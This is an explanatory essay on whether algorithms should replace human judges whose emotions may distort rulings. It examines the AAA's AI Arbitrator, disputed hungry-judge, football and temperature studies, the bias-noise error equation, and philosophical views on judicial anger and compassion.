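# Preferring Algorithms to Emotionally Compromised Human Judges

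## What is the argument for replacing an emotional judge with an algorithm?

Courts, hospitals, employers and armies rely on people to make decisions about other people. An alternative is to give all or part of the decision to an algorithm, a procedure that a computer follows to turn the facts of a case into a score, a ranking or a ruling. Supporters of algorithms often point to cost and speed. Some also argue that the human is emotionally compromised, meaning that anger, grief, fatigue or sympathy seems to have changed the decision in ways the merits of the case do not justify. Lawyers say this about tired judges. An Israeli intelligence officer said something similar about soldiers in mourning, adding that a targeting system had done the same work coldly.

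Bridget McCormack came to the argument by supervising judges. As chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, she oversaw about 1,000 judicial officers, and she went on to run the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that settles disputes outside the courts. In The Verge's February 2026 interview *The surprising case for AI judges*, she recalled a probate judge who apparently disliked her reforms. He emailed every probate court in the state, saying that she had said outrageous things at a forum. When she phoned to tell him that a colleague had been there and she had not, he answered, "Yes, you were." McCormack thinks that anyone who expects human beings "who get tired, who get hungry" to get everything right trusts the courts more than most people do.

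McCormack was speaking in support of the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025 to assess claims and draft awards, according to its *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. It began with construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. About twenty AI agents, programs that each do one part of the job, sort the claims and evidence, send both parties a summary to correct, and draft the award. A human arbitrator then changes anything she thinks is wrong and issues the award. McCormack told the legal podcast Lawyerist that the arbitrator need not accept the machine's reasoning. This is a hybrid procedure, in which a human sees an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. McCormack would not extend it to criminal cases, which she thinks belong in public courtrooms before publicly chosen judges. Her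 story also supports the argument less than it seems to, since she conceded that anecdotes prove little, and a judge who will not admit a mistake may be calm rather than emotional.

Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a debate speech from a media law conference, argues for replacing human judges entirely. It credits the words to the language model Claude, "as told to" the barrister Zoe McCallum, and warns that they are not necessarily either author's own view. The speaker says an AI judge does not get hungry and never has a "difficult morning". When answering the objection that AI systems are biased, the speaker says that judges are hardly representative of the public (70% of court judges used to be barristers) and that developers can reduce bias by choosing training data carefully. The economist Jennifer Doleac had already given critics of biased algorithms a similar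 answer, "Humans are biased." *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) quotes her as an example of a very common argument in writing about AI and law.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Feelings move human decisions away from what the merits of a case support.
2. Feelings do not move the algorithm in that way.
3. The algorithm has no fault of its own that is as bad or worse.
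4. Therefore the algorithm's decisions are fairer.

Popular versions tend to stop after the first two steps, and the conclusion does not follow from those. A coin has no feelings either.

Evidence that feelings distort judges' decisions comes largely from studies matching court records with events unrelated to the cases, such as meal breaks and football results. Other researchers dispute the best-known of these studies, on parole hearings before and after meals, and a footnote in the debate speech acknowledges this. Whether an algorithm avoids the distortion depends on the kind of algorithm. For language models, researchers have to test this by changing the emotional wording of a case, keeping the facts the same, and seeing whether the decision changes.

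The argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine has no equal or worse fault. Only side-by-side comparisons can support that claim, such as risk scores against judges at bail, triage rules against clinicians, automated screeners against recruiters, and targeting systems against soldiers. Chatziathanasiou gives three reasons to doubt software such as COMPAS, which provides judges with a risk assessment of the defendant. Leaving race out of the calculation may not help if other inputs correlate with race. The software is a commercial product, so outsiders have trouble checking how it works. And judges may accept the output without checking it enough (automation bias), which warnings do little to prevent. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, the head of civil justice in England and Wales said of decisions by language models that nobody had yet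 created the models that particular kinds of dispute would need and tested them for reliability and absence of bias.

McCormack answers that her association held its Arbitrator back until it was confident that the system did at least as well as human arbitrators, and that a law professor, John Choi, had tested it against a human baseline with excellent results. Doing at least as well as humans is the right standard, although the association was judging its own product. An imperfect machine can still compare well with a human judge. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat writes that he would have let a "judge-bot" rule on his traffic ticket. Its ruling might have been unfair, as might a human judge's.

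The test compares algorithms with human judges, so exaggerating the judges' faults makes it easier for an algorithm to pass. This is Chatziathanasiou's main worry about the hungry judge effect. If courts kept people in prison because judges were hungry, almost any software would be an improvement, and nobody would feel much need to examine it closely.

### Which feelings are supposed to do the damage?

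*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) separates feelings unrelated to a decision from feelings that form part of how a person pictures the thing to be decided. An incidental emotion, such as a bad mood after a lost football match, comes from outside the case. An integral emotion, such as anger at a cruel act or pity for a defendant, comes from the case itself. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of the psychology, puts the influence of integral emotions first among its eight themes.

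Impartiality means deciding a case by its relevant features, regardless of who is involved or how the judge feels. A lost football match is not one of those features. If judges give longer sentences to otherwise similar defendants after a defeat, something has gone wrong, and a researcher can tell this without knowing what any of the sentences should have been.

Anger at the crime may push a sentence too high, but unlike a stray mood, it may also be how a judge recognizes that the crime was grave, which is relevant to the sentence. To call the anger a defect, a critic needs an independent view of what the merits support. The premise that feelings lead decisions astray is therefore secure in principle for stray moods, though the size of their effect is an open question. It is much less secure for outrage and compassion, which are often the feelings people have in mind when they want an algorithm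 to replace a judge.

### What kind of algorithm?

The same word covers at least three kinds of system, and "it has no emotions" means something different for each.

A fixed formula adds up points for stated facts about a person, such as age and earlier convictions. The result is usually a risk score, which estimates the chance of a future event such as reoffending. Emotion can't affect the calculation, so the same record gives the same score at nine in the morning and just before lunch. Emotion can still influence the score earlier, through the people who chose the points or wrote the record. If a police officer arrested someone in anger, the formula counts that arrest like any other.

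A trained classifier derives its weights from past cases, instead of using weights set by programmers, and then sorts new cases into groups, such as likely and unlikely to reoffend. (Some risk scores come from trained classifiers, so the categories overlap.) What the classifier learns depends on what the past cases record. If they record how judges ruled, it learns to predict judges' rulings. The effects of one judge's occasional bad moods will mostly average out over thousands of cases, because the moods match nothing in the files. But the classifier will reproduce a steady sympathy for one sort of defendant in every case.

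A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers, reasons and decides in words. That text is full of human emotion, and a defendant's plea also reaches the model as text. An emotional plea can change the model's output whether or not the model feels anything. Notre Dame's *Can we trust AI to judge* describes a test called CALM, which its developers presented in 2025. They introduced irrelevant changes, such as an emotional tone or invented sources, to models grading written answers and found that these could sway even the most advanced models of the time. Grading answers is very different from sentencing, and models have changed since, but the result shows that language models are not indifferent to emotion by definition.

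Much of the debate fails to distinguish between these systems. The hungry-judge argument developed partly around risk scores, which are guaranteed not to have moods. The debate speech and the AI Arbitrator concern language models, where someone has to test whether that is true.

### Bias, noise and the size of an error

To judge how much better an algorithm's decisions would be if it had no moods, we need to distinguish bias from noise. Bias is error that leans the same way on average across many decisions. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster tightly in the wrong place, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight, while a noisy team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye.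 From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, we can still see the scatter but can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Similarly, we can measure noise among judges without knowing the right answer to any case.

The noise in real decisions can be very large. Among American asylum judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. This gap is weak evidence about emotion, since the two judges may have held steady and opposite views for years. Kahneman and his co-authors also give a more relevant example, in which the same software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days and their estimates differed by 71% on average. Some passing state may explain that difference, though it need not be an emotional one.

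Bias and noise combine in a simple equation. Take the error in each decision, meaning the decision minus the right answer; square it, so that errors in opposite directions do not cancel; and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the usual measure of their spread. To see why, write each error as the average error plus a remainder. Squaring gives the average error squared, the remainder squared, and a cross term that multiplies the two. The remainders average to zero, so the cross term disappears when one takes the mean. Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" and yet extremely important when he talked to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Its importance is that, as he told Thought Economics, bias and noise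 contribute to error "on the same basis".

Now imagine a run of identical cases in which the right sentence is 24 months. A judge gives 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6. An algorithm gives 32 months every time. The judge has no bias and a noise of 6, so the error is 36. The algorithm has no noise and a bias of 8, so its error is 64. The perfectly consistent machine is the worse of the two. Different numbers turn the result round:

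| Who decides | Average sentence (months) | Standard deviation | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 24 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Algorithm that always gives 32 | 32 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Algorithm that always gives 28 | 28 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Judge with a wider scatter | 24 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge whom the crime makes too severe | 30 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 72 |

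A machine with no noise is more accurate than the judge in the top row if its fixed sentence is less than 6 months from the right one. Even the 32-month machine is slightly more accurate than the judge whose anger adds 6 months.

The equation also shows how much of the gain comes from removing emotion. Suppose the first judge's moods, independently of everything else, would alone cause sentences to vary with a standard deviation of 2 months. Moods then account for 4 of the 36 points of error, and the same judge would still score 32 if their mood never varied. Those 32 points may be a good reason to want more consistency, but they are not evidence that the judge is emotionally compromised.

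Psychologists have found that consistency can improve predictions. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and in nearly all of them the formulas did as well or better. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that even crude formulas, such as ones that give every factor equal weight, often beat experts. Formulas do well largely because they weigh the same facts in the same way each time. However, these studies tested predictions that could be checked against later outcomes, such as university grades, and a judge's sentence has no such outcome to check it against.

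### Consistency, accuracy and fairness

The worked example assumed that 24 months was right. Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), argue that computation cannot supply the answer in some cases, because the law rests on values that people are still contesting. These cases involve facts the law never anticipated, standards too imprecise to determine which side of the line a case falls on, or considerations that have no common measure. McCormack accepts part of this. She says that new statutes will always need interpreting, but that most disputes fall under a rule courts have already interpreted, and she wants the law to be more predictable in those disputes.

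When the right answer is in doubt, bias is hard to measure, but noise can still be measured by comparing judgments of the same case. A fixed formula run a hundred times on the same file will give the same result every time, while a hundred judges will disagree. The formula would therefore look excellent in an audit that measured only noise, even if every sentence it produced were 8 months too long.

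Accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose two equally large groups of defendants have cases that are alike and deserve 24 months. An algorithm gives everyone in one group 20 months and everyone in the other 28. Its sentences are consistent within each group, their average is exactly right, and their mean squared error is 16, well below the first judge's 36. Yet it clearly favors the first group, whose sentences are 8 months shorter for the same kind of case. An auditor would have to compare the groups to see this, because averages over all defendants would not show it.

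People may also want something from a judge besides a correct result. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a comment on the debate speech, grants that humans are far more biased than AI systems but says that judgment by machine still "doesn't feel right". He explains this by suggesting that people sense differences between cases that they cannot put into words. If so, the complaint is about accuracy, because the machine misses things that matter. McCormack cites research on procedural justice showing that people who lose a case trust the institution more if they felt heard and understood the reasons. She thinks this favours the machine, because her AI Arbitrator goes back to the parties with its summary until they agree that it has their claims right, which courts could do only by spending much more money.

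## How far do passing moods change what human judges decide?

Researchers can't randomly assign bad moods to working judges, so they rely on outside events, ideally ones whose timing nobody in court chose. Well-known studies have used football results, meal breaks and hot weather. Only the football results clearly work through an emotion. Hunger is a bodily state and heat is part of the surroundings, though either might affect a decision by worsening someone's mood. People arguing for algorithms tend to group these findings together, as Doleac did when she mentioned hunger and football in the same sentence.

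### Football and juvenile sentences

The most careful evidence comes from Louisiana, where couples schedule weddings around Louisiana State University (LSU) football games. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) uses the state's juvenile court records from 1996 to 2012. The sample covers first-time offenders aged 10 to 17 with a single offense who were sentenced in the working week after a Saturday in the football season, with or without a game. It includes 9,234 juveniles and 209 judges. Every juvenile was sentenced to a period of custody or probation, and the average was 514 days.

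A defeat shocks only fans who expected a win. Eren and Mocan therefore used the Las Vegas point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect a team to win or lose, to identify upsets. Bookmakers favored LSU by four points or more in 122 games, and LSU lost 14 of them. Given the spread, the result is close to chance, so the cases that reach court after an upset should resemble those in other weeks. They also can't reflect a burst of crime after the game, because sentencing usually came about two months after the first hearing.

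Upset losses led judges to give sentences about 32 days (6%) longer. The effect lasted the whole working week and disappeared by the next. Unexpected wins had no detectable effect, and neither did losses in games that bookmakers expected to be close. Upset losses also didn't make judges more likely to choose custody over probation.

The increase was 72 days among judges who had bachelor's degrees from LSU, and 11 days, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among the others. This suggests that the judge's own feelings are responsible, because a gloomy prosecutor or defendant would presumably be just as gloomy before a judge who had studied elsewhere.

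The increase fell mostly on Black defendants, whose sentences rose by 43 days after an upset loss, compared with 5 days for white defendants. Apart from the effect of upset losses, Eren and Mocan found no difference in sentence length between Black and white juveniles with comparable cases, so the bad mood seems to have created a disparity that was otherwise absent. The estimates for Black juveniles were similar whether the judge was Black or white, but the estimate for Black judges is based on few cases and could be due to chance.

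These estimates are imprecise. The 32-day figure has a standard error of 13 days, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 58 days, and it is based on 14 football games. The evidence for a difference between Black and white defendants is weaker, since it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. But the main result held under many changes of method. Upset losses by five other college teams, including Stanford and Ohio State, had no effect on Louisiana judges, nor did LSU games that had not yet taken place. The records omit the roughly 20% of cases that judges dismissed. If judges in a bad mood dismissed fewer cases, some weaker cases would have stayed in the data and pulled the average sentence down, so the true effect could be larger.

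### The hungry judges

The best-known study of this kind, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after the break. The proposed explanation was that repeated decisions mentally deplete judges, who then fall back on the easy option of refusing. Favorable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. Kahneman edited the paper for the journal and later helped make it famous by describing it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

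The conclusion assumes that the order of the cases was unrelated to their strength. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked on the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, those prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Lawyers with several clients may also have put their best cases first.

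Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern held when they took legal representation into account, but they did not report how much smaller it became. Representation alone can't explain the whole drop. Even if every prisoner without a lawyer came last, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, much less than the observed fall from 65% to zero.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found another explanation, in which the judge makes no mistakes at all. He wrote a short computer simulation that works like this:

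1. Create 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favorable ruling, as in the real data.
2. Give each case a length. Favorable cases take 7.37 minutes on average and unfavorable ones 5.21, with random variation around each average (a standard deviation of 2 minutes).
3. Let the judge hear the cases in order and keep a running total of the time. If the next case would bring the total to 60 minutes or more, she takes her break first and opens the next session with that case.
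4. Group the rulings by their position in the session, and work out the percentage of favorable rulings at each position.

Suppose a judge is 54 minutes into a session. A typical unfavorable case would end just after the 59-minute mark, so she hears it. A typical favorable case would run past 61 minutes, so it waits until after the break. This effect grows as the break approaches. With 5 minutes left, only 12% of favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavorable ones. Since 36% of all cases are favorable and 64% are unfavorable, the shares that fit are 0.36 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04 and 0.64 × 0.46 ≈ 0.29, so favorable cases make up only about 13% of those she would still start. The postponed cases then raise the favorable rate at the start of the next session. Sessions also reach a twelfth or thirteenth case mainly when many of the earlier cases were quick refusals.

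The simulated judge's favorable rate fell from about 45% to nearly zero, even though the program did not include hunger or fatigue. But this drop depended on giving the simulated judge a rough idea of how long the next case would take. Danziger and his co-authors said that the real judges did not know the details of upcoming cases, although a thick file or a waiting lawyer might have given them a clue. When Glöckner removed the simulated judge's advance knowledge, the decline disappeared. A decline of about 15 percentage points returned when he added a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another and, as in the original study, excluded the last 5% of cases in each session.

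Glöckner concluded that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, which leaves part of the original drop unexplained. He found the high success rate first thing in the morning especially hard to explain, because the board was unlikely to hold cases over to another day. The people who had supplied the data would not let the original team share it, so he could not check.

In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens objected that the effect was too large. He put it at about two standard deviations, as large as the height difference between young men and women in the Netherlands, and argued that if hunger affected people's minds that much, driving before lunch would be illegal. Laboratory work supports his doubts. Glöckner cites a study in which 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations,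 a result consistent with zero.

Lakens thinks psychologists should dismiss the finding outright. His argument rules out hunger as the main cause of the drop, but hunger could still account for a small part of it. A judge who has ruled on a dozen prisoners may also be more tired than a volunteer in a laboratory.

### Does the hungry-judge story support AI in court?

Chatziathanasiou concludes from this criticism that there is no hungry judge effect and that nobody should cite it in favor of AI in law. He worries that the story makes almost any software look like an improvement. If Israeli legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he argues, they would have created new risks "without even fixing an existing problem." He also notes that far-right populists in Germany cited the hungry judges to demand less funding for courts (a "diet") and harsher sentences.

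In Glöckner's simulation every ruling is correct, so an algorithm that replaced the judge would have no errors to correct. If it heard the same cases under the same time limits, its share of favorable rulings would fall in exactly the same way. If the decline occurs because prisoners without lawyers go last and usually lose, the obvious remedy is to give them lawyers. And if judges refuse parole because they are hungry, a court could try more frequent breaks before adopting an algorithm.

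But the claim that no effect exists is too strong. Glöckner said that the original study had overestimated the effect of fatigue, but that his results did not rule one out. Chatziathanasiou's worry about public trust is a good reason to check a damaging claim before repeating it, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

His objection also leaves half of Doleac's sentence unrefuted. He grants that human bias might be a valid argument for decision aids, and his doubts about football studies are brief and general. The Louisiana study doesn't share the main defect of the parole study, because a football score doesn't affect which cases a court hears on Monday.

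### Hot days and asylum

Holger Spamann, a Harvard law professor, has rechecked several findings of this type. The American Judges Association's *Forget About Getting Proper Sleep; You Will Not Hurt Anyone?* (2017) reported his "four severe reservations" about a study in which US federal judges punished more harshly on the Monday after the clocks went forward. One was that the result covered only one of at least two ways a sentence can be harsh. His dispute about hot weather lasted longer and shows how such a finding can fail when rechecked.

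Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, matched about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004 with the local weather. For every extra 10°F, the chance of asylum fell by 1.07 percentage points, or 6.55% of the average grant rate, even though the judges sat in climate-controlled buildings. They linked this to research on how temperature affects mood and willingness to take risks. The result passed some sensible checks; for example, the weather on the day before or after the decision made almost no difference.

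Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found several errors in the data. The court in Arlington, Virginia, had been assigned the weather of Arlington, Texas. Daytime temperatures followed Greenwich time instead of local time. All the cases from 2001 were missing because there were no carbon monoxide readings for that year. And 27% of the supposed decisions were cases that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, which the analysis counted as denials. Fixing these errors shrank the estimate by almost two thirds, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data to 1990–2019, the sign flipped, and judges appeared slightly more generous on hot days. He doesn't believe that result either, and thinks the true effect is probably zero.

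In their reply, *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) accepted several of the corrections but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". They reached this conclusion by leaving out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases. Many of those applicants were fleeing forced sterilization or abortion under the one-child policy, and Heyes and Saberian argued that judges decided such claims by different and clearer criteria.

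| Analysis | Change in asylum grants per extra 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Heyes and Saberian, original | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Spamann, weather from the right places and times | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Also with 2001 restored and distant pollution readings removed | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Also with only the cases a judge decided, using official records | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Heyes and Saberian, reply, without Chinese applicants | −0.97 | 0.48 |
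| Spamann, 1990 to 2019 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the exchange in the style of a court judgment and sided with Spamann. One judge granted asylum to none of the Chinese applicants and another to 90%, though the rates should have been similar if clear criteria had left judges with little discretion. Roodman also applied the reply's method to the Chinese applicants alone and found that they were granted asylum markedly more often on hot days, which would be strange if judges had no discretion.

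Roodman also tested a second finding by Heyes and Saberian, that California's parole board released fewer prisoners in warm weather. Their corrected estimate for 2012 to 2015 was that the release rate fell 3.6 points for each 10°F rise in temperature. In data for the next four years, Roodman found a fall of 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

Roodman thinks the only viable explanation for all these results is "filtration", the tendency of researchers and journals to keep striking findings and discard dull ones, often without realizing it. Evidence from other courts mostly supports his view. Evans and Siminski (2021) applied similar models to 2.8 million criminal cases in the Australian state of New South Wales, and most of their estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error. Spamann found no effect in about 470,000 sentencing decisions by US federal judges. Studies in Texas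 and India found harsher outcomes on hot days, but Roodman notes that they have not had the same scrutiny.

### How large is the effect of a mood?

The temperature dispute should make us more cautious about football too. Heyes and Saberian's result also passed its placebo tests, in which researchers substitute an irrelevant event and check that the effect goes away. Roodman points out that such tests can't distinguish a real effect from a chance pattern that somebody has selected. So it is only mildly reassuring that Stanford's defeats had no effect in Louisiana. A similar result from other courts would be stronger evidence.

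Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, studied 1.5 million US decisions over three decades. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum petitions on the day after their city's professional football team won than on the day after it lost. The effect fell mostly on applicants without a lawyer. Federal district judges were 0.6 percentage points less likely to impose a prison sentence after a win, but only if they were born in the state where they now lived. Lawyers and defendants don't differ according to where the judge was born, so Chen and Loecher take this as clean evidence that the judges themselves were responding to the games.

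The pattern fits the one in Louisiana, where judges with closer ties to the team reacted more. But dividing judges into subgroups also gives researchers more chances to find something by luck. Chen and Loecher report as well that bad weather has the opposite effect to a win, whereas Spamann found no detectable effect of six weather measures on asylum over roughly the same period. Somebody is wrong about the weather, or the answer depends heavily on how one measures it. (Spamann is no enemy of football effects as such. According to Eren and Mocan, he and Chen had reported one on asylum decisions in 2014.)

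Taken at face value, the effect of football results is small compared with the differences between judges. After adjusting for the types of cases they hear, the grant rate of an asylum judge at the 75th percentile of generosity is over 20 percentage points higher than that of a judge at the 25th. If judges' grant rates follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. If half of all decisions follow a win and half a loss, football adds a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The error equation uses the squares of these numbers, which are about 0.5 for football and 225 for the differences between judges.

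Football is only one source of bad moods, but the Louisiana figures can be used to estimate the effect of more frequent ones. If a judge felt as bad in half of all weeks as judges did after an upset loss, and added 32 days to every sentence in those weeks, mood would make sentences vary by a standard deviation of 16 days. Sentences for simple battery, a common offense in the data, had a standard deviation of 194 days, so mood would account for 0.7% of the variance. With the 72 days found for LSU graduates, the share would rise to about 3.4%. Some of the variation in battery sentences reflects real differences between cases, so mood would account for a larger share of the unjustified variation.

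The true effects may be smaller than the published ones. Glöckner cites a large project that repeated psychology experiments and found effects half the original size on average. Halving the Louisiana result would leave about 16 days, or 3% of the average sentence. The surviving evidence therefore supports a shift of a few percent in sentence length and around one percentage point in yes-or-no decisions. It also supports larger shifts for judges who care about the team and no detectable shift in some courts. These figures cover only moods that come from outside the case. They don't measure how judges respond to a sympathetic defendant or show whether such a response is always a mistake.

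An effect of this size matters to the teenager who spends an extra month on probation because of a football game. But an algorithm without moods would do better than the judge only if its own errors were very small. Suppose a judge's sentences are exactly right in good weeks and 32 days too long in bad weeks, and the two are equally common. The sentences are 16 days too long on average, with a standard deviation of 16 days, so the mean squared error is 16² + 16² = 512. An algorithm that made every sentence 23 days too long would have a mean squared error of 529, which is slightly worse.

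## Is emotion always a defect in a judge?

Hardly anyone would defend adding a month to a teenager's probation because LSU lost a football game. People disagree more about integral emotions, such as pity for a defendant, and philosophers disagreed about them long before anyone could build a machine to judge cases.

### The ideal of the dispassionate judge

In book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle sets out the argument that laws rather than a king should govern a city. Supporters of this view say that passion corrupts even the best rulers, whereas law is "reason unaffected by desire." They point to doctors who fall ill and call in other doctors because they do not trust themselves to judge their own case. They also say, in a remark close to the modern argument for algorithms, that patients who suspected their enemies had bribed the doctor would rather be treated from a book.

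Aristotle also recognizes the counterargument that laws are general, so somebody has to deal with the particular cases lawmakers did not foresee. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

Chapter 26 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) lists what makes a good judge, including a grasp of equity, indifference to wealth and patience in listening. A good judge can also set aside "all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion" when judging. Even compassion can do harm, because a judge who favors one side of a dispute out of compassion does so at the other's expense.

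Most lawyers now accept that judges have feelings, and the usual view is that judges should set them aside. Sonia Sotomayor told the US Senate in 2009, before she joined the Supreme Court, that judges are not robots and have to recognize their feelings "and put them aside." Terry Maroney's *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* treats even this view as part of an old "cultural script", a story that lawyers keep repeating about how good judges behave. Maroney, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the script is wrong about human nature, because emotion does not always make people biased or irrational.

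The legal profession does not consistently expect judges to be dispassionate either. The American Bar Association's definition of judicial temperament, quoted in Simple Justice's *An Homage to Judicial Anger* (2012), begins with compassion and also includes freedom from bias, although Hobbes would have thought compassion a threat to that freedom.

### When is a judge right to be angry?

The case against dispassion starts from the claim that an emotion contains a judgment about the world. Most psychologists who study emotions hold this view, as do philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum. In *Angry Judges*, Maroney (2012) explains that an angry person thinks someone has culpably harmed a person or thing she cares about, and that she can do something about it. If she thinks she caused the harm herself, she will feel guilty instead. If an earthquake caused it, she will feel sad, and if she thinks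 she is powerless, she will probably be afraid.

Anger contains a judgment, so it can be right or wrong. The Roman philosopher Seneca thought it was always wrong, because people get angry over things they value too highly, such as their pride. Aristotle thought people could feel too little anger as well as too much. Someone who felt nothing when a stranger attacked his mother would value her too little. Maroney sides with Aristotle and proposes that a judge's anger is justified if it passes three tests.

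- **The facts must be right.** A Florida judge was furious with a group of traffic defendants who had apparently ignored an order to appear. He had them jailed, and officers strip-searched them. In fact a court officer had sent them to the wrong room, where they were waiting as instructed.
- **The anger must be relevant to the decision.** A judge who is still seething about the lawyer in the previous case fails this test. So does one who punishes a client because his lawyer is annoying.
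- **The values behind it must be good ones.** Maroney compares two judges who ordered officers to tape a defendant's mouth shut. One defendant had punched his own lawyer and drawn blood, while the other had merely talked back. She thinks only the first judge was entitled to be angry. Nor may a judge resent a defendant for pleading not guilty or appealing, since the law gives defendants those rights.

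The second test excludes incidental anger by definition. The other two apply to integral anger, and some of it passes them, especially at sentencing, when the court has already established guilt. Maroney argues that anger at that point shows victims that they matter and treats the defendant as someone who could have chosen differently. But a judge who calls the defendant a "scumbag" has moved from anger to contempt, which implies that the judge is the better human being. She says that judges' authority does not entitle them to claim superiority.

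Even justified anger can impair judgment. Maroney reports that angry people tend to think less deeply, rely on stereotypes and feel certain too early. In mock-jury experiments, people already angry about something irrelevant blamed defendants more and punished them more heavily. She also writes that anger helps judges stay attentive through a long and dull court list, and can give them the nerve to rule that a police officer has lied under oath. She recommends that judges notice and manage their anger, since trying to suppress it usually backfires.

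This account is better at evaluating anger afterwards than at preventing mistakes. In court, the angry judge has to apply the tests herself, and by Maroney's own evidence she is likely to feel surer than she should. Maroney also acknowledges that irrelevant anger rarely shows up in court records, because judges seldom recognize it in themselves, let alone admit it. Relevant and irrelevant emotion can also mix. If a judge arrives angry and a defendant is slow to sit down, she may take it as defiance, and the case itself will then seem to give her a reason for her anger.

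Some people who defend emotion in judges do not defend anger. Nussbaum, in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), argues that ordinary anger includes a wish for payback, and that making the wrongdoer suffer does not restore what the victim lost. She wants judges to consider what a punishment would achieve. Someone can therefore accept that emotions contain judgments and still agree with Hobbes about anger.

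### What happens to people who stop feeling?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a different kind of argument in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in brain tumor surgery. Elliot's intelligence and memory were intact, but he felt very little, even about his own misfortunes. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage through a series of bad decisions. In the laboratory he could list the options in a social problem and predict their consequences, but then said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

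Lack of feeling helped another patient with similar damage when he drove to the laboratory on an icy road. He stayed calm where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. The next day it was a handicap, when Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit. He spent most of half an hour going through the reasons for and against each, until Damasio picked one for him.

Damasio's group then tested such patients with a card game in which players choose from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but contain such large penalties that players lose a net $250 over every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but players gain a net $250 over every ten. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a $100 deck. The patients did not show this warning response and kept choosing the $100 decks.

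Later work weakened the explanation. The bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy people. They may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble unlearning a preference, not because they lacked a gut feeling.

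Even if Damasio was right, his findings give us little reason to keep machines off the bench. His patients suggest that a human judge who felt nothing, as Hobbes recommended, might decide badly or hardly decide at all. But a risk score doesn't need emotions to weigh the facts, because its programmers have already settled how much each one counts.

### Feeling without taking sides

Adam Smith tried to remove partiality from moral judgment without removing emotion. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he tests a reaction by asking whether an impartial spectator could share it. This imagined observer has no stake in the matter, but he pictures himself in the position of each person involved and feels a weaker version of what he would feel there. The victim's fury is usually too strong for the spectator to share, so a just punishment is based on the spectator's indignation rather than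 the victim's rage.

Smith was wary of pity for criminals. He observed that people tend to feel sorry for an offender once he is harmless and about to suffer, and he warned that "mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent." He wanted people to counter their compassion for the offender with a wider compassion for everyone he might have hurt. Smith's spectator can feel for people who are not present, whom ordinary sympathy tends to leave out.

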